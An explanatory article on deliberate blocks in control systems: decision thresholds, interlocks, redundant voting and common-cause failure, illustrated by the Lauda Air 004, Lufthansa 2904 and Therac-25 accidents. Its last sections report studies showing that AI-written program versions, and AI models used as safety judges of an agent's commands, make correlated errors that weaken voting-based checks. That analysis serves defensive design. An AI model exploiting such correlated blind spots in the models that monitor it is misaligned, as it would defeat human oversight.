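# Deliberate inertia and blocking mechanisms as safety features in autonomous control systems

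## What it means to build resistance to action into a control system

A control system measures something, compares the measurement with a target and acts on the difference. A thermostat does this when it switches a boiler on and off, and autopilots and the computers that run chemical plants work the same way. Engineers usually want such systems to respond quickly, but many systems also contain blocks, which are built-in mechanisms that stop or postpone an action the system would otherwise take. For example, a microwave oven will not start with its door open, and a bank's software may hold a large transfer until the next day.

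Blocking an action prevents harm if the action would have been a mistake, but causes harm if the action was needed. How much resistance a system should have therefore depends on how much harm each of these errors, acting wrongly and wrongly blocking an action, would cause, and on what happens to the machine while it waits.

### The control loop

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the standard parts in its glossary entry *Control Loop*. Sensors measure the process and send their readings to a controller. The controller compares the readings with set points and sends commands to actuators, such as valves, switches and motors. Any change in the process produces new readings, and the cycle repeats.

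The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a hazard analysis method, adds another part, the process model, which is the controller's stored picture of the thing it controls. If the process model shows a car in Park when the gearbox is in Reverse, even a fault-free controller can issue a dangerous command.

A block can sit at several places in the control loop. A block between sensing and deciding holds back evidence, for instance until a signal has lasted a set time or has appeared on more than one sensor. A block within the decision raises the amount of evidence the controller needs, or adds a person who must agree. A block between deciding and acting keeps a finished command from reaching the actuator. Interlocks, which forbid an action until stated conditions hold, usually act at this last point. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from obedience, because equipment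 or people may disregard a command, and designers sometimes want them to when obeying would cause a loss.

A block late in the loop can catch errors from anywhere before it, but only if it has its own measurements of the process. An interlock that shares a faulty sensor with the controller will let the wrong command through. For this reason, HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for sites with major accident hazards, calls for protective systems that are sufficiently independent of the control system. Designers have to check for shared power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance procedures.

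### Needless action and missed action

A needless action is one the system should not have taken. Process engineers call this a spurious trip, which usually results in lost production. A missed action occurs when the system should act but doesn't, or acts too late. For equipment that rarely has to operate, engineers express the risk of a missed action as the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the equipment does not do its job when needed.

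Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and they describe the list as provably complete. The command may be missing when it is needed, or given when it is dangerous. It may come too early, too late or out of order. A command that has a duration may stop too soon or go on too long. Timing faults are also either missed or needless action when each moment is considered separately. Braking that starts late is missed action until the brakes come on, and braking that goes on too long is needless action from the moment it should have stopped.

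An airliner may run off the end of the runway if its automatic brake fails to act after touchdown, or if the brake acts during take-off, especially after V1, the speed beyond which the crew should no longer try to stop. No fixed amount of resistance to braking suits both situations, so any block on the brake must depend on whether the aircraft is landing or taking off.

A block that only makes action harder reduces unnecessary actions but delays or prevents some necessary ones. If a plant raises its shutdown pressure from 8 bar to 9, for example, fewer harmless surges will stop production, but more real faults will get worse before the plant shuts down. The higher threshold doesn't make surges easier to distinguish from faults. A block can reduce both kinds of error only if it adds new information, such as a reading from a different kind of sensor or an inspection by someone at the equipment.

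### The decision threshold

How sure should a system be before it acts? Let p be the probability that the need for action is real, F the loss from acting needlessly and M the loss from failing to act. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)F. Holding back has an expected loss of pM. Acting is the better choice when

(1 − p)F < pM, that is, when p > F/(F + M).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this kind of threshold for programs that sort cases into two classes. In medicine, *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting M for B and F for H makes the two formulas the same.

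The medical version also shows that both losses are differences between the outcomes of acting and not acting. M is only the damage that acting would have prevented, which may be much less than the total damage.

For emergency braking, F might be 10, for a jolt and a small risk of a rear-end bump, and M might be 1,000, for a collision that braking would have avoided. The threshold is then 10/1,010, or about 1%. A car should therefore brake at p = 2%, even though there will be nothing in the road 49 times out of 50. According to Elkan, the essence of such decisions is that it can be best to act as if the less probable case were true. If braking would only halve the damage, M falls to 500 and the threshold rises to about 2%.

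The numbers are reversed for a program about to delete a file permanently. F is 1,000, the loss if somebody needed the file, and M is 10, the loss from keeping a useless one. The threshold is 1,000/1,010, or about 99%. If the program is 95% confident that the file is useless, it should still keep it, since deletion has an expected loss of 50 and keeping it has one of 9.5. If a recycle bin makes recovery easy, F might drop to 10, which lowers the threshold to 50%. Making an action reversible can thus provide much of the protection that a block would.

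The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M, but that ratio can change from one decision to the next, so *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) allows a separate threshold for each case. In Elkan's example, the action is a card company's refusal of a payment. In his illustrative figures, refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance plus the forgone income of 2% of the purchase, while refusing a fraudster is worth $20 and saves the amount of the purchase. The company should then refuse a $20 purchase if the probability of fraud is above about 34%, and a $1,000 purchase if it is above just under 4%. The forgone 2% is included because a missed opportunity is also a cost, provided that all the entries are measured from the same baseline.

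The formula is reliable only if p is accurate. *To do or not to do* (2021) says the estimates must be calibrated, so that about 90% of the cases rated at 90% turn out to be real. Scores that only rank cases from less to more suspicious are not enough. Miscalibration does the most damage near the ends of the scale, where both examples above have their thresholds. If the deletion program computes 99.5% and the true figure is 90%, it goes ahead with an expected loss of 100, compared with 9 for waiting. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple and common type, tend to give estimates too close to 0 or 1 even when they rank the cases correctly, and he recommends finding a working threshold by experiment.

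Djulbegovic and colleagues also require the probability and the losses to be independent of each other. A doctor deciding whether to continue blood thinners after a clot can easily violate this requirement, because a second clot is both the event whose probability the doctor estimates and the harm the treatment is meant to prevent. An engineer who lets the severity of a fault inflate p, and then counts severity again in M, makes the same mistake.

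These conditions are hard to meet for rare emergencies because there are few cases to check an estimate against. This is probably one reason so many blocks are plain rules. "Do not start with the door open" requires no estimate of p, though whoever wrote the rule still judged F and M, perhaps without putting numbers on them.

### When waiting for information pays

The threshold also determines how much new information is worth. A volume on medical testing (National Academies Press) describes an exercise test that puts the probability of disease at 0.98 if the result is abnormal and 0.76 if it is normal. A doctor who would treat at 0.76 would treat after either result, so the test cannot change the decision. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, defined two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one and treat at once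 above the upper one. The test is worth its risks only when the probability falls between them.

Suppose a car's sensor reports an obstacle that has a 5% chance of being real, and that a collision counts as a loss of 1,000 and needless braking as a loss of 10. Braking at once has an expected loss of 9.5. A block that prevents braking below 10% confidence raises this to 50. A block that waits for confirmation from a second sensor lowers it to 1.45, before counting the delay, if that sensor's errors are independent of the first's and it detects 99% of real obstacles and gives a false alarm in 10% of cases without one. The delay matters only if the obstacle is real, and with these invented figures waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay adds less than about 160 to the loss, roughly a sixth of a full collision. At motorway speed, the delay could easily add more.

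### Safe states, and why doing nothing is not always one

The discussion so far has treated "holding back" as a single option with a single penalty. In a physical system, holding back leaves the machine in a particular state, which may be harmless or lethal.

The safe state is the condition a system should enter when something is wrong. For a circular saw, it is a blade at rest. In a fail-safe design, the fault itself puts the system into its safe state. For example, air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so if a pipe splits or a carriage uncouples, the pressure escapes and the brakes come on, even if no one has noticed the leak. When stopping would be dangerous, a fail-operational design keeps the system working through a fault. Some aircraft carry three identical navigation units and a circuit that compares them, so the aircraft can still navigate when one unit fails.

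A lift that stops between floors is a nuisance, but its brake holds the car while the passengers wait for a repair, which can take an hour. An aircraft that loses all thrust has no such safe state, because it starts to descend and loses more height every minute. A controller that shuts down on any sign of trouble therefore suits a lift but could destroy an aircraft. In the threshold, F for a needless shutdown is small for the lift and enormous for the aircraft.

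Designers have to decide which harm they are guarding against before they can choose the safe state. Stopping a lift is safe against some dangers, but in a fire it can trap people between floors. Similarly, when the power fails, people escaping a fire need a locked door to open, but a warehouse owner needs it to stay shut.

HSE separates protective actions that are passive, such as isolating the plant or removing power, from those that are active, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that slows a reaction. An active measure needs something to keep running, so its pumps and power supply become parts of the safety system that can fail. A designer can sometimes avoid this dependence by making inaction safe. Early Apollo spacecraft flew towards the Moon on a path that would have carried them back to Earth if the engine had failed to fire on arrival.

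### Blocks on starting and blocks on stopping

Blocking a start has very different effects from blocking a stop. HSE's guidance on trips and interlocks reflects this difference. A trip detects that the plant has left its safe limits and takes it to a safe state. An interlock prevents an operator or the control system from doing something that might create a hazard. Interlocks reset themselves by nature, but HSE advises against self-resetting trips unless there is adequate justification. In a plant whose safe state is "off", this keeps stopping easy while requiring a deliberate act to restart.

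*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, a set of 2016 lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, describes a chemical reactor that needs blocks on both starting and stopping a flow. Catalyst flowing into the reactor produces heat, and water carries the heat away. The computer must not open the catalyst valve unless the water valve is open, or close the water valve while the catalyst valve is open. If the water does stop, the computer must close the catalyst valve promptly, and any resistance to doing so is dangerous. A general rule to freeze all the valves when in doubt would then leave catalyst flowing into an uncooled reactor.

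Where stopping is safe, a designer can also let more people stop the system than start it. Leveson and Thomas describe an arrangement in which any of several operators can abort an operation without going through a chain of command. This saves time, but each operator may assume that somebody else will act.

The main kinds of block differ in their release, meaning whatever lifts the block or lets an action past it:

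- An interlock releases when stated conditions hold.
- k-out-of-n voting lets the system act when at least k of n redundant channels call for action.
- A confirmation delay ends when a signal has persisted for a set time or number of readings; a rate limit lets a change through, but only at a capped speed.
- A shield tests each proposed action while the system runs, and replaces those it cannot show to be safe.
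- A requirement of human approval ends when an authorised person agrees.
- A time lock lets an approved action take effect after a fixed wait.
- A preference for inaction, built into a software agent, gives way when the case for acting is strong enough.
- A political veto lapses when its holder consents or when others have the votes to override it.

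## Interlocks that forbid an action until conditions hold

An interlock is the easiest of these blocks to write down, because it is just a list of conditions joined by "and":

permit = C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ

A single false condition stops the command, however good the other reasons for acting may be.

Each condition added to an interlock makes it less likely to allow a needless action but more likely to block a needed one. Suppose an interlock has six conditions, and each wrongly reads false once in 1,000 times, independently of the rest. The interlock will then block a legitimate command about six times in 1,000. If each condition wrongly reads true once in 100 times, also independently, all six will be wrong together only once in a trillion times. The true rate is nearly always higher, because conditions that look separate often depend on the same sensor, wire or lever.

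Engineers can build interlocks mechanically, electrically or in software. In a mechanical interlock, a bar or bolt obstructs the lever until something else moves it away. An electrical interlock puts switches in series, so that current reaches the motor or valve only when all of them are closed. Both types block the action as soon as a condition fails. A software interlock checks stored values against the required conditions and issues the command only if they are met. It is cheap and easy to change, but the stored values may be wrong or out of date by the time the command takes effect.

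### Railway signals and trapped keys

Railways have used interlocks at junctions since the 1840s. A signaller there controls the points, which steer a train onto one track or another, and the signals that tell drivers to stop or proceed. Clearing a signal for a train to take a branch line goes roughly like this:

1. The signaller sets the points for the branch. In a mechanical signal box the levers connect to a grid of steel bars, and the bars jam the points lever if a signal over those points already shows "proceed".
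2. In a powered system, a detector beside the track reports that the points have really moved. The signal lever stays locked until it does, since the position of a lever in the signal box proves nothing about the rails outside.
3. The signaller pulls the signal lever. It moves only if all the points on the route are in position and every signal for a conflicting route shows "stop".
4. The same movement locks the points and the conflicting signals, so nobody can change them while the signal is clear.
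5. The route stays locked until the train has passed. If the signaller cancels the signal first, the lock holds until an approaching train has had time to stop.

Without the last two steps, the interlock would confirm that the route was safe but let someone move the points under a train a minute later. A good interlock therefore keeps its conditions true as long as the action depends on them.

A trapped-key system does this without wiring. On an electric kiln, for example, one key fits both the power switch and the door. While the power is on, the switch holds the key. Turning the power off frees the key, and removing the key bolts the switch in the "off" position. The operator can then unlock the door, but the door lock holds the key until someone shuts and locks the door again. Because the switch and the door need the same key, the kiln cannot be powered while it is open.

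Machines that a person can walk into often have a second key, which the worker carries inside. The first key stays trapped until the second is back in its lock, so a colleague cannot close the gate and restart the machine. A duplicate key would defeat this arrangement, so sites must strictly control spares. Some locks contain a timer or a rotation detector, because a heavy machine may keep turning long after its power is off.

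### Why a broken wire should block

Designers usually make interlock wiring fail-safe by letting current mean "permitted" and no current mean "blocked". Many railways detect trains this way. A small current runs through the rails and holds up a relay, and the signal can clear only while the relay is up. When a train arrives, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, so the current bypasses the relay and the relay drops. A snapped wire or a flat battery also makes the relay drop. If an arriving train instead switched a current on, a broken wire would look the same as an empty track.

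The price is that trains sometimes queue for a fault in a cable. That is acceptable because a stopped train is usually safe.

This kind of wiring protects only against lost current. If insulation wears through, a wire may touch a live one and pick up unintended current. Engineers call this a hot short, and an interlock responds to it as it would to a real permission signal.

### Lauda Air 004

On 26 May 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 was climbing out of Bangkok on its way to Vienna when the thrust reverser on its left engine deployed. A thrust reverser turns part of an engine's airflow forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. The aircraft broke up within about half a minute, and all 223 people on board died.

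The 767's designers had meant the reversers for use on the ground only. The official account, Thailand's Aircraft Accident Investigation Committee's *Lauda Air B767 Accident Report* (1993), describes two hydraulic valves in series. An isolation valve let pressure into the system, and a directional control valve sent it to the side of the actuators that pushed the reverser open. Each valve needed three closed switches:

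| | Isolation valve | Directional control valve |
|---|---|---|
| Fire switch | In its normal position | In its normal position |
| Air/ground switch | Both main landing gears out of the tilted position | Both main landing gears out of the tilted position |
| Reverse lever | Lifted more than 10 degrees | Lifted more than 29 degrees |

The pilot could not lift the reverse lever unless the forward thrust lever was at idle. Springs returned both valves to their safe positions if electrical power failed.

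The six switches amount to only about two safeguards, because the fire switches stay closed throughout a normal flight, the air/ground switches depend on the same sensing system, and one lever operates the other pair. In effect, the interlock tested whether the aircraft was on the ground and whether the pilot wanted reverse thrust. Those are the right conditions to test, and the cockpit recording contains no sign that the pilots tried to select reverse.

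However, an "auto-restow" circuit bypassed all six switches because it had to work in flight. If a sensor detected that either half of a reverser had moved out of its stowed position, the circuit opened the isolation valve so that hydraulic pressure would push that half back. Once the circuit operated, only the directional control valve prevented the pressure from opening the reverser.

Either an electrical fault or dirt could make that valve fail. In tests, one of 599 solenoids, the electromagnets that operate the valve, moved at only 8.2 volts, and the worst hot short investigators identified could supply 22.6 volts for one second. Dirt inside the valve could send pressure to the wrong side. A false restow signal was also plausible, since inspections after the accident found restow sensors out of adjustment on about 40% of the reversers checked.

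About six minutes after the start of take-off, a warning light for the isolation valve came on. The captain said it was going on and off, which may have been the auto-restow circuit cycling. The crew looked up the light in their handbook, which contained a warning that "additional systems failures may cause in-flight deployment" but no instruction to act. The reverser deployed about nine minutes later.

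Even so, the committee could not establish what caused the deployment. The wreckage was too badly damaged, and investigators received the directional control valve nine months late, after someone else had partly dismantled it. A restow command combined with a second fault is a plausible explanation, which tests support but do not prove.

The last safeguard was an automatic cut in engine power, which worked but was too slow. The engine needed six to eight seconds to slow to idle, and simulations suggested that the deployed reverser initially cost the aircraft about 25% of its lift. In the simulator, Boeing's chief 767 test pilot could recover the aircraft only by applying full opposite controls within four to six seconds. Boeing had demonstrated reverser deployment in flight for certification, but at low speed and with the engine already at idle. For faster flight, the company and the US Federal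 Aviation Administration (FAA) had relied on analysis.

The FAA ordered airlines to deactivate the reversers until Boeing modified them. The new design separated stowing from deploying, with a dedicated stow valve, a motor-driven isolation valve and shielded wiring for the critical circuits. The committee thought these changes should prevent deployment in flight even after several failures.

### Lufthansa 2904

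On 14 September 1993, an interlock delayed braking on a Lufthansa Airbus A320 after it touched down at Warsaw in heavy rain. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

The conditions for slowing the aircraft appear in the Polish investigation, the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). Once the crew had selected them, the devices worked as follows:

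- The ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to destroy their lift, extended if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kg.
- The thrust reversers deployed only if both shock absorbers were compressed. Wheel speed could not release them.

The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which the report describes inconsistently. One passage states that they were available above a reference speed calculated by the brake computer, and that the 72-knot test did not apply. Two others say the brakes depended on the wheels reaching 72 knots.

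The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, and had added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as their manual allowed. They also banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind. But the wind had shifted as a storm front crossed the airport, and at touchdown they had a tailwind of about 18 knots, against a limit of 10. The flight recorder shows what followed:

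| Seconds after first contact | Distance from start of runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | Right main gear registers contact |
| 4 | 1,113 m | Crew pull the reverser levers to full |
| 9 | 1,525 m | Left main gear registers contact |
| 11 | 1,680 m | Spoilers fully extended |
| 14 | 1,900 m | Reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 m | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

The left shock absorber took nine seconds to compress because the bank put the load on the right side and the extra speed kept the wings lifting. The two shock absorbers needed a combined load of 12,600 kg, or about 21% of the aircraft's weight. Spoilers help to put that weight on the wheels, so the interlock blocked them until a condition was met that they help to produce. The alternative condition, wheel speed, could have allowed the spoilers to deploy without that load, but it wasn't met, probably because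 the left wheels were touching too lightly, or sliding too freely on the water, to spin up.

The interlock's delay may well have made the difference between stopping and crashing, but only because the aircraft landed so far along the runway and so fast. The commission estimated an average deceleration of about 2.1 metres per second squared once the braking devices were working. At that rate, an aircraft braking from the first contact would have stopped after about 1,820 m, about 200 m before the end of the runway. This estimate is optimistic, because tyres grip poorly while the wings still carry most of the weight. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and treated the design as a limit on their options. It also found that they could still have abandoned the landing.

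Because the pilots could not override the interlock, the commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency control that would operate the spoilers and reversers regardless of the sensor readings. It also wanted the manual to give longer landing distances for approaches at increased speed.

This kind of override would bypass the interlock, as the auto-restow circuit did on the 767. It would be safer in one respect, because a person would have to use it deliberately, but its wiring would still be there in flight. If deaths are the only measure of loss, the threshold from the previous section can be roughly estimated. With F = 223 for a reverser that opens in the air and M = 2 for one that opens late on the runway, a reverser should stay shut unless the probability that the aircraft is on the ground is at least 99%. If everyone at Warsaw had died, M would have been 70 and the threshold about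 76%. Two accidents are too few to settle the true figures, but they suggest why designers would accept some reversers opening late to avoid one opening in the air.

### The Therac-25

The interlocks on both aircraft relied on physical switches and valves. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied much more on software. It could treat shallow tumours with a beam of electrons or turn the beam into X-rays for deeper ones. Feitelson explains in the lecture slides *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that the electron treatment used a weak beam that magnets spread over the patient, while making X-rays required a far stronger one. The strong beam was extremely dangerous if the equipment for X-rays was not in place.

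*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the paper on which those slides are based, compares the machine with its predecessor. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. For the Therac-25, AECL left out some of this hardware and relied more on the computer for safety. It kept some hardware protection, including a system that cut the power after certain faults. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died.

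One of the software's faults, a race condition, shows how a coded interlock can fail. Several tasks ran at once and shared variables, so one task could change a variable between another task's test of it and the action that followed. For instance, the program might check that the settings matched, even though the operator was still editing them. A railway interlocking would have a similar fault if it proved the route but did not then lock the points.

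The older Therac-20 provides the best evidence that the missing hardware mattered. After the accidents, investigators found related faults in its software too, but its hardware interlocks had prevented any injuries. The two machines differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it does show that a reliable interlock can hide defects in whatever it protects. The Therac-20's years of safe use were partly due to its interlocks, and anyone who took them as evidence that its software was safe would have been badly misled.

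AECL made a similar mistake in its safety analysis. It left programming errors out of its 1983 fault tree, a diagram of how failures could combine to cause harm, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to it selecting the wrong mode. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number.

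After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty microswitch and changed it. A consultant to the clinic recommended an independent position sensor for the turntable, which moves the equipment for each treatment into the beam. In November 1985, a Canadian regulator asked for more hardware interlocks. Four more overdoses followed before AECL announced a fuller set of changes in February 1987. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so little is known about how the company made its decisions.

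The changes included the turntable sensor and a hardware circuit that could stop the beam without relying on the software. Such independence can disappear again. Three decades later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### Conditions that stand in for the facts

According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents have come from errors in the requirements, such as conditions or situations that nobody had allowed for, rather than from coding errors like those in the Therac-25. The Warsaw accident was closer to a requirements error. According to the commission, the A320's logic did what its designers had specified, but the specification did not suit that landing.

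Both interlocks were meant to check whether the aircraft was on the ground, but no sensor measures that directly. They relied on proxies, measurable quantities that usually accompany ground contact. The A320 used load and wheel speed, and the 767 used the tilt of its landing gear. The nine-second delay was also measured by proxy. The recorder registered contact only when a shock absorber had compressed far enough to close its switch, so the left wheels may have been lightly touching the runway before then.

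Other interlocks have the same weakness. A trapped-key interlock shows that the key is back in its lock, which normally means that nobody is inside the machine. A railway relay shows that current is flowing through the rails, which normally means that there is no train, but rust or crushed leaves can insulate the wheels from the rails and hide a train. People can also make the signal false on purpose, as workers do when they tape down the switch on a guard.

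Lowering the A320's load setting from 6,300 kg to 2,000 kg on each shock absorber would probably have raised the spoilers sooner at Warsaw, but a hard knock or a faulty switch could then more easily have released them in the air. Adding an alternative proxy, as Airbus did with wheel speed, helps only if the two proxies fail for different reasons. At Warsaw, high speed kept load off the wheels and also made them more likely to slide on the water. Redundant sensors, the subject of the next section, would not have helped, because three accurate load sensors would all have measured too little load.

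Designers choose proxies that work in ordinary operation, and in an ordinary landing the weight settles quickly and the wheels spin up at once. In a fast landing on a flooded runway, both signals arrive late, just when the crew most need to brake. Shields and other more elaborate systems can calculate their conditions from the machine's current state, but they still depend on what the sensors can measure.

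An interlock can sometimes measure the harm itself. Leveson and Turner describe a circuit that AECL added to the Therac-25, which detected an unsafe level of radiation and shut off the beam after a single pulse. The circuit protected against a wide range of faults because it didn't need to check the turntable, the settings or the program. But it could act only after the first pulse had reached the patient. That is tolerable when one pulse does little damage and the beam can stop immediately. A mechanism that acted only after the reverser opened would not have helped the Lauda crew, who then had at most six seconds to recover.

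## Voting among redundant channels

A designer who does not want to rely on one sensor can install several and have them vote. Each sensor and the circuits that turn its reading into a signal to act form a channel. In k-out-of-n voting, the system acts when at least k of the n channels send that signal.

Suppose each channel misses a real emergency with probability m and calls for action needlessly with probability f, and that the channels err independently.

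- In 1-out-of-2 voting, either channel can trigger the action. The system misses an emergency only if both channels miss it, which has probability m². It acts needlessly if either channel errs, which has probability 1 − (1 − f)², or about 2f.
- In 2-out-of-2 voting, both channels must agree, so the formulas swap. The probability of missed action is about 2m and that of needless action is f².
- In 2-out-of-3 voting, at least two channels must make the same mistake. Exactly two miss with probability 3m²(1 − m) and all three with probability m³, which add up to about 3m². The same reasoning gives about 3f² for needless action.

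With m and f both at 0.01, the results are:

| Arrangement | Missed action | Needless action |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1-out-of-2 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 2-out-of-2 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

When a system acts only if at least k of its n channels vote to act, k simultaneous errors cause a needless action and n − k + 1 cause a missed one. The same counts apply to committees that decide by majority or unanimity.

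A 2-out-of-3 vote misses less and acts needlessly less often than a single channel because the extra channels add information, which raising the threshold on one sensor does not do. A 1-out-of-2 vote misses even less, but it acts needlessly about 67 times as often as 2-out-of-3. In the notation of the first section, 1-out-of-2 is the better choice only if pM is more than 99 times (1 − p)F. For the emergency brake with F = 10 and M = 1,000, this would require a real obstacle to be present about half the time.

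### Faults that stay hidden between tests

A shutdown valve may sit open for years, and if it jams, nobody knows until someone tests it or an emergency occurs. The probability that it has jammed therefore grows with the time since the last test. Let λ be the rate of such undetected failures and T the interval between tests. The probability that a channel has failed by time t after a test is about λt, so the average over the interval is about λT/2.

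For 1-out-of-2 voting, both channels have failed by time t with probability (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the test interval. Squaring the single-channel average would give only (λT)²/4. The true average is higher because each channel is most likely to be broken late in the interval, when the other is too. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand on the probability of failure on demand, derives the whole family of formulas. The figures below use one of its examples, with one undetected failure per million hours and a test every year.

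| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | λT/2 | 0.0044 |
| 1-out-of-2 | (λT)²/3 | 0.000026 |
| 2-out-of-2 | λT | 0.0088 |
| 2-out-of-3 | (λT)² | 0.000077 |

These approximations assume that the channels are identical and independent, with a constant failure rate and a small λT. They also assume that staff test all the channels at the same time, that each test leaves them as good as new, and that testing and repair take negligible time. Repair time is not always negligible. If staff disconnect both channels of a 1-out-of-2 system for a month to repair one of them, while the plant keeps running, the repairs add about 0.0015 to the average, which is 57 times the figure in the table. PTQ (2024), a refining magazine, warns against using such simplified formulas in real calculations. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives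 the fuller versions from the international standard, which include repair times.

The rate of needless trips requires a different calculation because a channel's false trip is usually obvious. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the rate for 2-out-of-3 voting as 6s²R, where s is each channel's rate of false trips and R is the repair time. Any of the three channels can trip falsely first, at a total rate of 3s, and one of the other two must then do so before the repair is finished, which has probability 2sR. If each channel trips falsely once in ten years and repairs take 100 hours, a 1-out-of-2 system shuts the plant down needlessly once every five years, and a 2-out-of-3 system does so about once in 1,500 years.

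2-out-of-3 voting keeps protecting against false trips only if somebody notices the first false vote. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* gives a discrepancy alarm, which sounds when channels disagree, as one way to catch it. Without an alarm, a channel stuck at "trip" can turn 2-out-of-3 voting into 1-out-of-2 without anyone noticing.

Frequent needless trips can also lead to necessary trips being missed. Ye points out that operators lose trust in a system that keeps tripping and may bypass it, sometimes permanently.

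### Common-cause failure

Freezing weather can block the pipes to all three redundant pressure sensors, or one technician can miscalibrate all three. Engineers account for such common-cause failures with the beta factor, β, the fraction of a channel's failures that affect every channel at once.

If 10% of the misses in the 2-out-of-3 example are shared, their probability is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Voting cannot remove these misses because all three channels are wrong together. They alone are more than three times as likely as the 0.0003 calculated for independent misses. The independent part adds 3 × 0.009², or about 0.00024, for a total of about 0.0012. Voting therefore reduces the miss probability by a factor of about 8, instead of 34. Adding more channels would barely help, because the total cannot fall below βm, which is 0.001 here.

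For hidden faults, the 2-out-of-3 formula becomes ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT/2. With β at 10%, the result for the example in the table rises from 0.000077 to 0.0005, and shared failures account for about seven-eighths of the new total. Needless trips would occur about once a century instead of once every 1,500 years. Ye notes that one handbook omits the independent term for trips and keeps only the shared one.

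The consultancy exida explains that a higher β slightly reduces missed actions in 2-out-of-2 voting. Either channel's failure can cause a miss, so two failures that coincide result in one missed action instead of two. In the running example, missed actions fall from 2% to 1.9%, but needless actions become about eleven times as likely.

A beta factor based on equipment failures also leaves out cases like the Warsaw landing, where no sensor had failed.

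### What happens when a lane fails

British Rail and two manufacturers developed Solid State Interlocking in the 1980s to replace the relays that controlled signals and points. Three processors, or lanes, run the same interlocking logic, and the system votes on their results. If one lane fails, the system keeps working with the other two.

The two remaining lanes have to agree, so the system has in effect changed from 2-out-of-3 to 2-out-of-2 voting. If they disagree, there is no majority, and the safe response is to hold the signals at "stop". This change suits a railway because, with the error rates used above, it would lower the chance of wrongly clearing a signal from 0.0003 to 0.0001, although it would raise the chance of wrongly holding a train from 0.0003 to 0.02.

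In a reactor's shutdown system, the action is the shutdown, so the same rule would make the system more likely to fail to shut down when it needs to. A designer can instead count a dead channel as a constant vote to shut down, which leaves 1-out-of-2 voting among the rest. A voting system needs a rule for how to count a broken channel, and the right rule depends on which state is safe.

The three lanes of Solid State Interlocking run the same program, most of which one person wrote. Voting can override a faulty chip, but it can't catch a programming mistake that would give the same wrong answer in every lane.

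### Programs written by AI

One proposed remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested it with 27 programmers from two universities. The programmers' versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the programmers. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed a screening test. On a million random inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the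 circle passing through all three, although a smaller one is enough when the points form a long, flat triangle.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and a vote easily removes an outlier like that. About 32% of the trios failed on some inputs, compared with 44% of the single programs. Those trios failed on about 416 inputs on average, roughly as many as an ordinary faulty program. The experiment also used only one specification, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to other software.

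Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and the figure dropped below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the language or the prompt.

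### AI models as voters

Models can also vote while a system runs, for example on whether an agent's next command is safe. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 sentence pairs. Each model had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If they had made errors independently at the same rates, the expected number of such pairs would have been less than one.

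Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of independent votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between two models' errors. With r = 0.391, nine models count as about 2.2 votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/r, or about 2.6. The beta factor would describe this pattern poorly because it assumes that a shared cause affects every channel, while these errors also overlapped in pairs and other subsets of the models.

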